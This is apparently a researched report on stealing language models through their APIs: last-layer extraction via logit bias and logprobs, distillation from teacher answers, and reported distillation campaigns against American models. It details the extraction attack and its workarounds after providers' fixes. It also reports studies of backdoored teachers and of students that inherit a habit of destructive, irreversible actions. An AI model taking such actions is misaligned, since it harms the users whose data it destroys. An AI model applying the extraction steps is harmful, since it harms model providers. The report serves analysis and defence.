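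The attacker can also build a substitute for the matrix from the logits for A, B and C. Its row for "cat" is (2, 0, 1), its row for "dog" is (1, 1, 0), and so on. With this substitute, the hidden vector (2, −1, 1) gives exactly the logits for D. The substitute is the true matrix multiplied by an unknown 3 × 3 matrix, and the attacker cannot learn from any query which of the two versions the developer uses.

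Computers round their results, so no output of a real model is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much the outputs varied in each independent direction and looked for a sharp drop. This gave the hidden dimension to within one for five of six open models, with up to 65 billion parameters. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

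### Extracting the layer from commercial models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. But OpenAI's service returned logprobs, the logarithms of probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less often.

An attacker can combine the two features to find any token's logit relative to that of the most likely token. Suppose the attacker adds 20 to the logits of four unlikely tokens, which pushes them into the top five. If one of them now has a logprob of −1.50 and the token that was originally most likely has −3.75, the first token's logit is 2.25 higher. Without the bias, it would be 17.75 lower. Each query reveals four logits, so a complete set for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the hidden dimension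 takes fewer queries, since the attacker needs logits for just over *h* tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions they recovered were correct, but asked them not to publish two of them.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
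| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting the full final-layer matrix only for OpenAI's ada and babbage models. After allowing for multiplication by an unknown matrix, the typical error in each number was less than 0.001.

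Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 and found a drop in the singular values between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would have raised their measurement. OpenAI did not confirm their figure, so it is much less certain than those Carlini and colleagues obtained.

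Finlayson and colleagues also viewed the weakness more positively, as a way for customers to check whether a provider had changed a model without telling them. They could do this because the set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature.

### How little of the model this is

The last layer is a small part of a language model. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version has a hidden dimension of 4,096, so its last matrix holds about 131 million parameters (4,096 × 32,000), or 1.9 percent of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, which has a hidden dimension of 8,192, the share is 0.4 percent.

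The method stops there because the rank argument works only for a linear step, and the layers below include nonlinear steps. Suppose a step replaces negative numbers with zero. It returns 3 for 3 and 0 for −2, and those outputs add up to 3. But it returns 1 for the sum of the two inputs, which is 1, so the attacker can't predict new outputs by adding up old ones. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this.

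*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* argues that a model's outputs may not even determine the weights in its lower layers. In the paper's toy model, the outputs left 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in one lower matrix undetermined, because the inputs never used most of the directions the matrix could act on. The layers of a real model may use far more of these directions. A rival could use any set of weights that works, but would have difficulty finding one.

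A rival who knows the hidden dimension knows something about the model's design and may be better able to guess its size. Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 were that size. But the rival does not gain the model's capability, because even the complete last matrix only converts a hidden vector into logits, and the layers that produce that vector remain secret.

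The extracted layer could still help a rival indirectly. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that an attacker that knows which combinations of logits are possible can work out a complete set from about 800 queries instead of 25,000. Complete sets are useful for distillation because they give the teacher's probability for every possible next token.

A limited search of work published up to October 2026 found no attack that recovered more of a deployed language model's weights, though an attacker who had done so without permission would have good reason not to publish. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single query to identify a model's number format, which does not reveal its weights. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while the newer GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

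### How the providers changed their interfaces

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers in December 2023. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its service after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted using logit bias together with logprobs. A customer wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Logit_bias does not work now*, that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported logprobs.

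This made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. An attacker can find the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token, which shows how far that token's score was below the top token's. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would raise the price of extracting the last layer of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from $512 to about $16,000. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering the features needed for this. OpenAI still documents logit bias on an undated help page, though some of its current models may not accept it.

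Providers could also mislead an attacker about the size of a model's hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues showed how to append random numbers to the vector, and matching columns to the matrix, so that GPT-2 Small appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. The extra numbers were too small to affect its predictions noticeably.

Anthropic's models were never vulnerable to this attack, because its API did not offer logit bias. Other providers can remove the feature, but this would inconvenience customers who use it to block particular words or control the form of an answer. Even then, a rival that wants a model's capability rather than its weights can train on the model's answers, which providers cannot remove.

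## Experiments that train one model on another's answers

To distil a model through an API, a rival collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, sends them to the model (the teacher), and records the answers. It then trains another model (the student) to predict those answers one token at a time. The student is usually an existing model that the rival fine-tunes, meaning that the rival continues training it from its existing weights.

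### Learning from probabilities and from text

For each token, the training program computes a loss, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's:

L = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability the teacher gives token *a*, *q*(*a*) is the probability the student gives it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

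Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent, while the student gives them 60, 30 and 10 percent. The loss is −(0.9 ln 0.6 + 0.08 ln 0.3 + 0.02 ln 0.1), or about 0.60. A perfect match would reduce it to about 0.38.

An API usually returns only text. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the rival has to assign that word a probability of 1 and every other word 0, so the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The text doesn't show the student that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. The rival could estimate the probabilities by repeating the question many times, but that is expensive.

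A student model can learn a lot from the small probabilities that a larger model assigns to wrong answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers divided the logits by a temperature of 20 before converting them to probabilities. If two digits have logits of 10 and 5, the first is about 148 times as probable as the second at the normal temperature of 1, but only about 1.3 times at 20, so the student can also learn from the less probable digit.

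In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 87 percent of the 3s in the test images, because the teacher's probabilities had shown which images of other digits looked a little like a 3. This rose to 98.6 percent when they adjusted one number that had made the student too unlikely to answer "3", though they used the test images to choose the adjustment.

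### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023, distillation from text looked like a cheap way to copy a chatbot. Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model and called the result Alpaca. The developers of Vicuna, a model trained in a similar way, claimed it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such students were as good as they seemed. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse.

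The students had learned mostly style. On prompts that ChatGPT had answered with a list, the original LLaMA produced a list 13 percent of the time, the student with the most training 81 percent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 percent. In one example, the student explained a machine-learning method with a confident overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was completely wrong.

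Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 on that test before training, 15 after training on the general conversations, and 27 after training on the targeted examples. ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted training closed 7 of the 11 points between the two models. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT's abilities broadly would take either an enormous set of answers or a better starting model.

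### Large gains from reasoning traces

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces that users can see. DeepSeek had trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company then used R1 to produce 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them.

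The best of these students, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and that version solved only 47.0 percent. Because both versions started from the same model, the comparison is unusually direct evidence of how much a rival can gain from a teacher, though a better method of reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap.

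*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) published its training data and tested the recipe in more than 1,000 experiments. The table gives scores as of June 2025 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and for students trained with four successive versions of the recipe. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

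| Training data | Samples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

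The smallest set of traces barely changed the student's AIME 2024 score and made it worse at programming, while the largest more than quadrupled the AIME score. The larger number of samples does not account for the whole difference, because the researchers also improved the questions and changed the teacher. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. DeepSeek reported 49.1 on GPQA Diamond for its 7-billion-parameter student, but Guha and colleagues measured 33.2 for the same model.

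These results are closer to the experiment with 6,000 targeted questions than to a refutation of the earlier finding that imitation teaches only style. The OpenThoughts training data covers mathematics, code and science, and the large gains came on tests of those subjects. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, the final student scored 10.2, slightly below the original model's 12.7.

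It is also unclear how much of the improvement since 2023 came from the traces, because researchers were starting from better models and using far more data. If the OpenThoughts3 traces average 7,000 tokens, the set contains 8.4 billion tokens, 56 times as many as the largest set in the 2023 experiments.

A controlled comparison by Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, suggests that a student model learns little from a teacher's answers to general prompts. The teacher was Qwen3-1.7B and the student was the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which originally scored 73.7 and 50.0 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Training the student on the teacher's answers to general prompts left its score at 49.2 percent. When the researchers first fine-tuned the teacher on ARC's training questions, the student's score rose to 57.3 percent,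 even though it was still trained only on answers to general prompts.

### Choosing the questions and the teacher

In most of their experiments, Guha and colleagues trained the same student model on 31,600 samples and changed one part of the training recipe at a time. The student's average score was 41.3 after training on programming questions from the two best sources, compared with 36.4 for a mixture from sixteen sources. Selecting difficult questions also helped, but removing answers that seemed wrong made no significant difference, so a rival may not need to check the teacher model's answers.

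The researchers also compared teachers. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller Qwen model, on several tests, including by 23 points on one set of engineering entrance questions. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better on average. When the training questions were mathematical, they scored 44.2, compared with 41.6 for students trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. QwQ-32B belongs to the same family as the student, which may have made its reasoning easier to imitate. In the 2026 post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, reports that the leading open projects have struggled to replace teachers like QwQ-32B with the strongest ones available.

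Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the same effect more systematically, in models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the student's loss on ordinary text, where lower is better, follows a formula of this form:

L_S = L_T + M × (A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ)ᵞ

*L_T* is the teacher's loss, *N* is the student's number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens the student learns from, and *M* measures how hard the teacher is to imitate. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. *M* rises as the teacher gets better relative to the student. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second.

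Suppose one teacher has a loss of 2.40 and a student trained on its predictions reaches 2.50, a gap of 0.10. A better teacher has a loss of 2.20, but its predictions are harder for this student to match, so the gap is 0.35 and the student reaches only 2.55. The student would do better with the weaker teacher. If the student were larger or had more data, the gap with the better teacher would shrink, and that teacher could become the better choice. A rival with more absorptive capacity can therefore make use of a stronger teacher.

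Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training on text. Ordinary training does at least as well when given enough data and computing power. Below a threshold of data or computing power that rises with the student's size, distillation is more efficient, provided that the teacher already exists or has other uses. A rival with query access meets this condition because the leader has already trained the teacher. But the students in these experiments learned from the teacher's full probabilities and were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned, so the measured thresholds do not apply directly to a rival that buys text.

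### A teacher that scores the student's attempts

On-policy distillation lets the student learn from its own mistakes. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token of it. For each token, the training program computes

ln(q(a) / p(a))

and adjusts the student to make the average as low as possible. Suppose a student writes "2 + 2 × 3 = 12", having given "12" a probability of 60 percent, while the teacher gives it 1 percent. The penalty for that token is ln 60, or about 4.1. For earlier tokens, where the two models agree, it is close to zero. The student therefore learns where it went wrong, whereas reinforcement learning usually provides one score for the entire attempt.

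Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on current training methods, relays a claim by Qwen3's developers that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time. The article lists several other recent models trained this way, including DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The developer usually makes the teachers by further training versions of the same model, each in one field such as mathematics or coding, and the student combines their skills. A developer that reports using distillation may therefore not have used a competitor's model.

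On-policy distillation also needs more access than a text-only API provides, because it uses the probability that the teacher assigns to each token the student wrote. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute these probabilities, but a customer who sees only the teacher's own text cannot. Asking the teacher to correct the student's attempts is no substitute, because corrections do not score every token. Lambert doubts that a rival could afford to use the strongest commercial models as graders throughout reinforcement learning, or that it would gain much by doing so.

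### Hidden habits and backdoors

A student model can pick up behaviour that nobody intended to teach it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts even when it could have archived or suspended them. They then had it do 400 harmless tasks, such as listing directories, and discarded every record that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe". A student trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model.

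The result varied greatly between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent. A comparison with a harmless teacher showed that some of the increase came from the training format rather than the teacher's habit. When the student could investigate before acting, the effect of the format disappeared, but the effect of the habit remained. In that setting, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of its attempts, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model. Earlier research had found that preferences could pass to a student even through lists of numbers, mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. A developer that distils a rival's model may therefore acquire faults that it cannot find by reading the training data.

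A backdoor makes a model do something unusual when its input contains a secret trigger. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse requests that contained a certain combination of common words, and the teachers refused at least 99 percent of them. After learning from the teachers' text, students refused about 1 percent of such requests, practically the same as before. Students that learned from full probabilities on general prompts refused 57.5 percent on average. Those prompts contained the individual words of the trigger, so the probabilities may have included a slight shift towards refusal that never appeared in the text.

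Students learned about test questions as well from their teachers' text as from their probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on GPQA questions, including ones from the test itself. The students' average score rose from 26.3 to 31.1 percent whether they learned from text or probabilities, although their training material contained only general prompts. The gain was smaller when the teachers' answers contained only numbers. This is weaker evidence because, in the one student the researchers checked, a teacher without the GPQA training produced more than half of the gain, and the remaining 1.5 points amount to three of the test's 198 questions.

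A plausible explanation is that extensive training on a subject slightly changes many of a model's answers, while a backdoor changes almost none unless someone uses the trigger. A backdoor resembles the password function from learning theory in this respect.

### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues thought that a student's abilities were roughly limited by its teacher's. DeepSeek's students fit this view, since none matched R1 on AIME 2024. Busbridge and colleagues' formula also gives the student a higher loss than the teacher, because it adds a positive term to the teacher's loss. But in some of their experiments, the student had a lower loss than the teacher. A capable student may learn the patterns in a weaker teacher's answers without reproducing all of its random errors.

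A rival can also get better answers than the teacher normally gives by asking each question many times and keeping the most common answer. When DeepSeek did this with R1, the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved rose from 79.8 percent on a single attempt to 86.7 percent. A student trained only on the most common answers could in principle learn to beat the teacher's single attempts. Guha and colleagues found no benefit from filtering answers by majority vote, but their student was much weaker than its teachers and may have had too much else to learn for the filtering to matter.

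More often, a student improves beyond what it learned from the teacher through further training. Other teams applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, producing the models AceReason and Skywork. In tests by Guha and colleagues, the student averaged 42.9 across twelve benchmarks, AceReason 52.9 and Skywork 51.6. The added training required problems with checkable solutions and the computing power to attempt them many times, but no further answers from R1.

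Reinforcement learning probably matters even more for long tasks. An AI agent that spends hours repairing a program may take hundreds of steps, and it has to detect when one has failed. To practise this, it needs an environment in which it can act and a program that can score the result. A teacher's answers supply neither. Lambert considers good prompts, especially those with such environments, often the hardest thing to obtain. He sees distillation as the start of a long process and thinks it contributes less to the final model now that developers use more reinforcement learning. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, not the result of a controlled experiment.

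### From small students to a rival at the frontier

These experiments mostly used students with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and the teachers were either open models or ones that developers have since surpassed. The large gains of 2025 depended on complete reasoning traces, which R1 and QwQ-32B output but most leading commercial models do not. A rival that sees only final answers or summaries of the reasoning may gain much less.

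A rival close to the frontier could gain more or less than these students. Its stronger starting model could learn from answers too difficult for a small student, but there would be fewer questions to which the teacher gives better answers. Suppose the teacher solves 90 percent of a million problems, and the rival's model solves 85 percent, all of them among those the teacher solves. Only 50,000 of the teacher's answers contain a solution the rival lacks. The rival could reduce its costs by asking only about the 150,000 problems its own model fails, but it would first need a way to identify them.

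## Reported distillation campaigns against deployed models, 2024 to 2026

The largest training set in the OpenThoughts experiments had 1.2 million samples. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, accuses a single Chinese developer of collecting more than ten times as many answers from Claude. The OpenThoughts researchers published their data and their student models' scores, but outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind Anthropic's accusation or compare the resulting model with one trained without Claude's answers.

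### The first accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Nathan Lambert recalls the accusation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post from February 2026. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had got around its safeguards to obtain hidden reasoning traces. Lambert thinks fear of distillation was also likely why Google began hiding the traces of its Gemini models.

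OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026 in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes its claim that Chinese developers had moved on from extracting reasoning traces and were now generating data with American models, cleaning it on a large scale and using it in several stages of training. OpenAI also said that the developers bought access through networks of unauthorised resellers.

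On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. That is a small number for training a leading model, but judging by the OpenThoughts results, it may be enough to teach a small model a narrow skill.

### Anthropic's figures

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. SCSP, an American think tank, reports the June figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

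An exchange can be a short question and answer or a long programming task. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns, and the table uses his assumption for all four companies.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at Lambert's rate | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
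| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

For comparison, Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open American model, on about 20 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected several times as much from Claude, while DeepSeek collected less than a fifth as much. Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model.

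The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A programmer who works with Claude all day could send that many, so each account might have looked ordinary on its own. Anthropic looked for similarities between accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Details attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

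If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is good evidence of who sent the requests but weaker evidence of what they did with the answers, because a researcher at Moonshot may also use Claude to fix a program or summarise a paper. SCSP cautions that no one has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict those companies' access to advanced chips.

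In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted further campaigns by several Chinese developers. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges and names Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. That total may overlap with the June figure. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that OpenAI separately disrupted an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

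### The market for access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but developers there can buy it from resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller sends its customers' prompts through the many accounts it controls with American providers and returns the answers, so the provider sees the reseller's accounts rather than the customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. The network replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

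Many of a reseller's customers presumably only want to use the model, and SCSP notes that buying from a reseller does not prove distillation. But every question and answer passes through the reseller, which could keep the conversations and sell them as training data. A developer that bought them would not have to query the model, and the provider's records would not link the developer to the answers.

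### MiniMax and the new Claude model

The MiniMax campaign is the most informative in Anthropic's February report because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic linked the accounts to MiniMax through details of the requests and the computers that sent them, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Almost all of the time between that release and MiniMax's own would therefore have gone to collecting answers, training on them and preparing its model for sale.

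The switch is weaker evidence that MiniMax was distilling at all, since ordinary customers also move to a better model on the day it comes out. MiniMax's programmers had reason to switch too, because US government agencies say they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write the company's software. The prompts are stronger evidence. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, and few people would use a chatbot that way for ordinary work.

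Anthropic could not measure how much Claude's answers improved MiniMax's model. It knew which answers it had sent, but not which ones MiniMax kept or what other data MiniMax used for training. Only MiniMax could have trained a second version without Claude's answers and compared the two.

### The US agencies' advisory

In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI repeated the accusation in September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

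The agencies claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

Their boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A large, well-organised campaign shows that a company thought the answers were worth collecting, but it doesn't show how much those answers contributed to the company's models.

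The advisory also lists twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3. Eight came out after R1's release on 20 January 2025, according to release dates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. DeepSeek cannot have trained the original R1 on answers from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they say the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, before the public could use GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

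The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot needed no covert access to it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about the advisory's claims that a particular model was trained on another.

### What Chinese researchers wrote themselves

Reuters found evidence independent of the American companies' logs by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report appeared in The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

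In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to teach a smaller model to plan the work of several AI agents.

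These papers are strong evidence that Chinese researchers train on American models' answers, because the researchers describe doing it. They are much weaker evidence of how China's best models were made, because the examples are small and GPT-4o was nearly two years old by February 2026. Reuters collected documents about distillation, so the number of documents does not show what share of Chinese AI work relies on it.

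Reuters found no document in which the Chinese government told companies to distil American models. But in January 2026, eight Chinese agencies encouraged distillation in general as part of a plan to spread AI through manufacturing. A factory can follow that advice by distilling a large Chinese model into a small one that runs on its own machines.

### Replies from China, and distillation in the West

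The Chinese companies have mostly denied the accusations or declined to comment. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation. However, a developer can change a model's architecture and also train it on another model's answers.

Responding to their American counterparts in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Some Chinese developers have since asked the industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

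The defence has some merit. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American developers routinely distil their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems, but breaking a contract is different from stealing. In Chengdu the American side said only that some of the activity could amount to theft. The complaint is strongest where developers opened accounts under false names or evaded a regional ban.

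Western researchers train on other developers' models too. Lambert's team used models to generate training data for Olmo 3, and he knows of no action against smaller developers who use commercial models this way. Capabilities also flow from China to the West. The teacher models in the OpenThoughts experiments included Chinese models whose weights anyone could download.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but not to how much its rivals learned from Claude.

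### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures lag as the time a follower takes to match a score the leaders have already reached. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Their scores differed by an average of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

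A small difference in score can change such a lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The first American model in Epoch's data to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. A score two points lower would have put Kimi K2.6 just below GPT-5, released in August 2025, and made the lag more than eight months. Lambert adds that the way Chinese developers approach the tests makes them look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

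### How much of the narrow gap comes from distillation

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between the two, saying that the progress of the companies it accused depends "in significant part" on American models.

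Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, because the best models now also need reinforcement learning. Most of the computing power for that goes into the model's own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. He grants that distillation can greatly improve a skill for which a developer has no training method of its own, and that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges were numerous enough to matter.

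DeepSeek showed that a developer can start this process without a teacher model. It trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The method was less efficient and produced reasoning that was harder to read. Chinese companies could also pay mathematicians and programmers to write worked solutions, as American developers do, but buying answers from a model is much cheaper. If they lost access to Claude, their costs would rise, but they could still make progress.

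The timing also counts somewhat against the official's claim. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, based on approximate readings from a chart in SCSP's report. Most of that drop came before late 2024, when the agencies say DeepSeek's organised campaign was under way. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points, although several Chinese companies were allegedly distilling by then. But earlier, less organised distillation may have helped close the gap, and without the later campaigns the gap might have grown more.

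A bigger problem is that the causes interact. Suppose a developer with weak engineers and no access to American models would be 18 months behind. Good engineers alone would reduce the gap to 12 months, access alone to 16, and both together to 7. If the developer had both, losing access would add 5 months and losing the good engineers would add 9. These add up to 14 months, more than the total improvement of 11, because each makes the other more useful, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

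Computing power is just as hard to separate. A developer that buys answers from Claude is in effect using Anthropic's chips, and Lambert thinks this is one reason distillation appeals to companies that cannot buy enough chips. A developer short of chips may therefore depend heavily on distillation, but it still needs some to train on the answers.

Public evidence does not show how much longer Chinese developers would take without access to competitors' models, but the claim that distillation is the main reason for their progress looks too strong. Distillation probably saved some companies time on agentic coding and tool use, which the largest campaigns targeted.

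### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from a Chinese company training the same model with and without answers from American models, then testing both versions. DeepSeek published a similar comparison for one of its small student models, but no company has published one for a leading model, and an accused company would have little reason to.

Outsiders could study what happens when a provider cuts off access, using the method that Lin, Qin and Xie applied to train patents. They could compare progress before and after new safeguards, between developers that relied on the protected models and those that did not, and between the skills the reliant developers had sought from those models and other skills. If the affected developers slowed down mainly in coding and tool use, that would be good evidence that distillation had mattered there.

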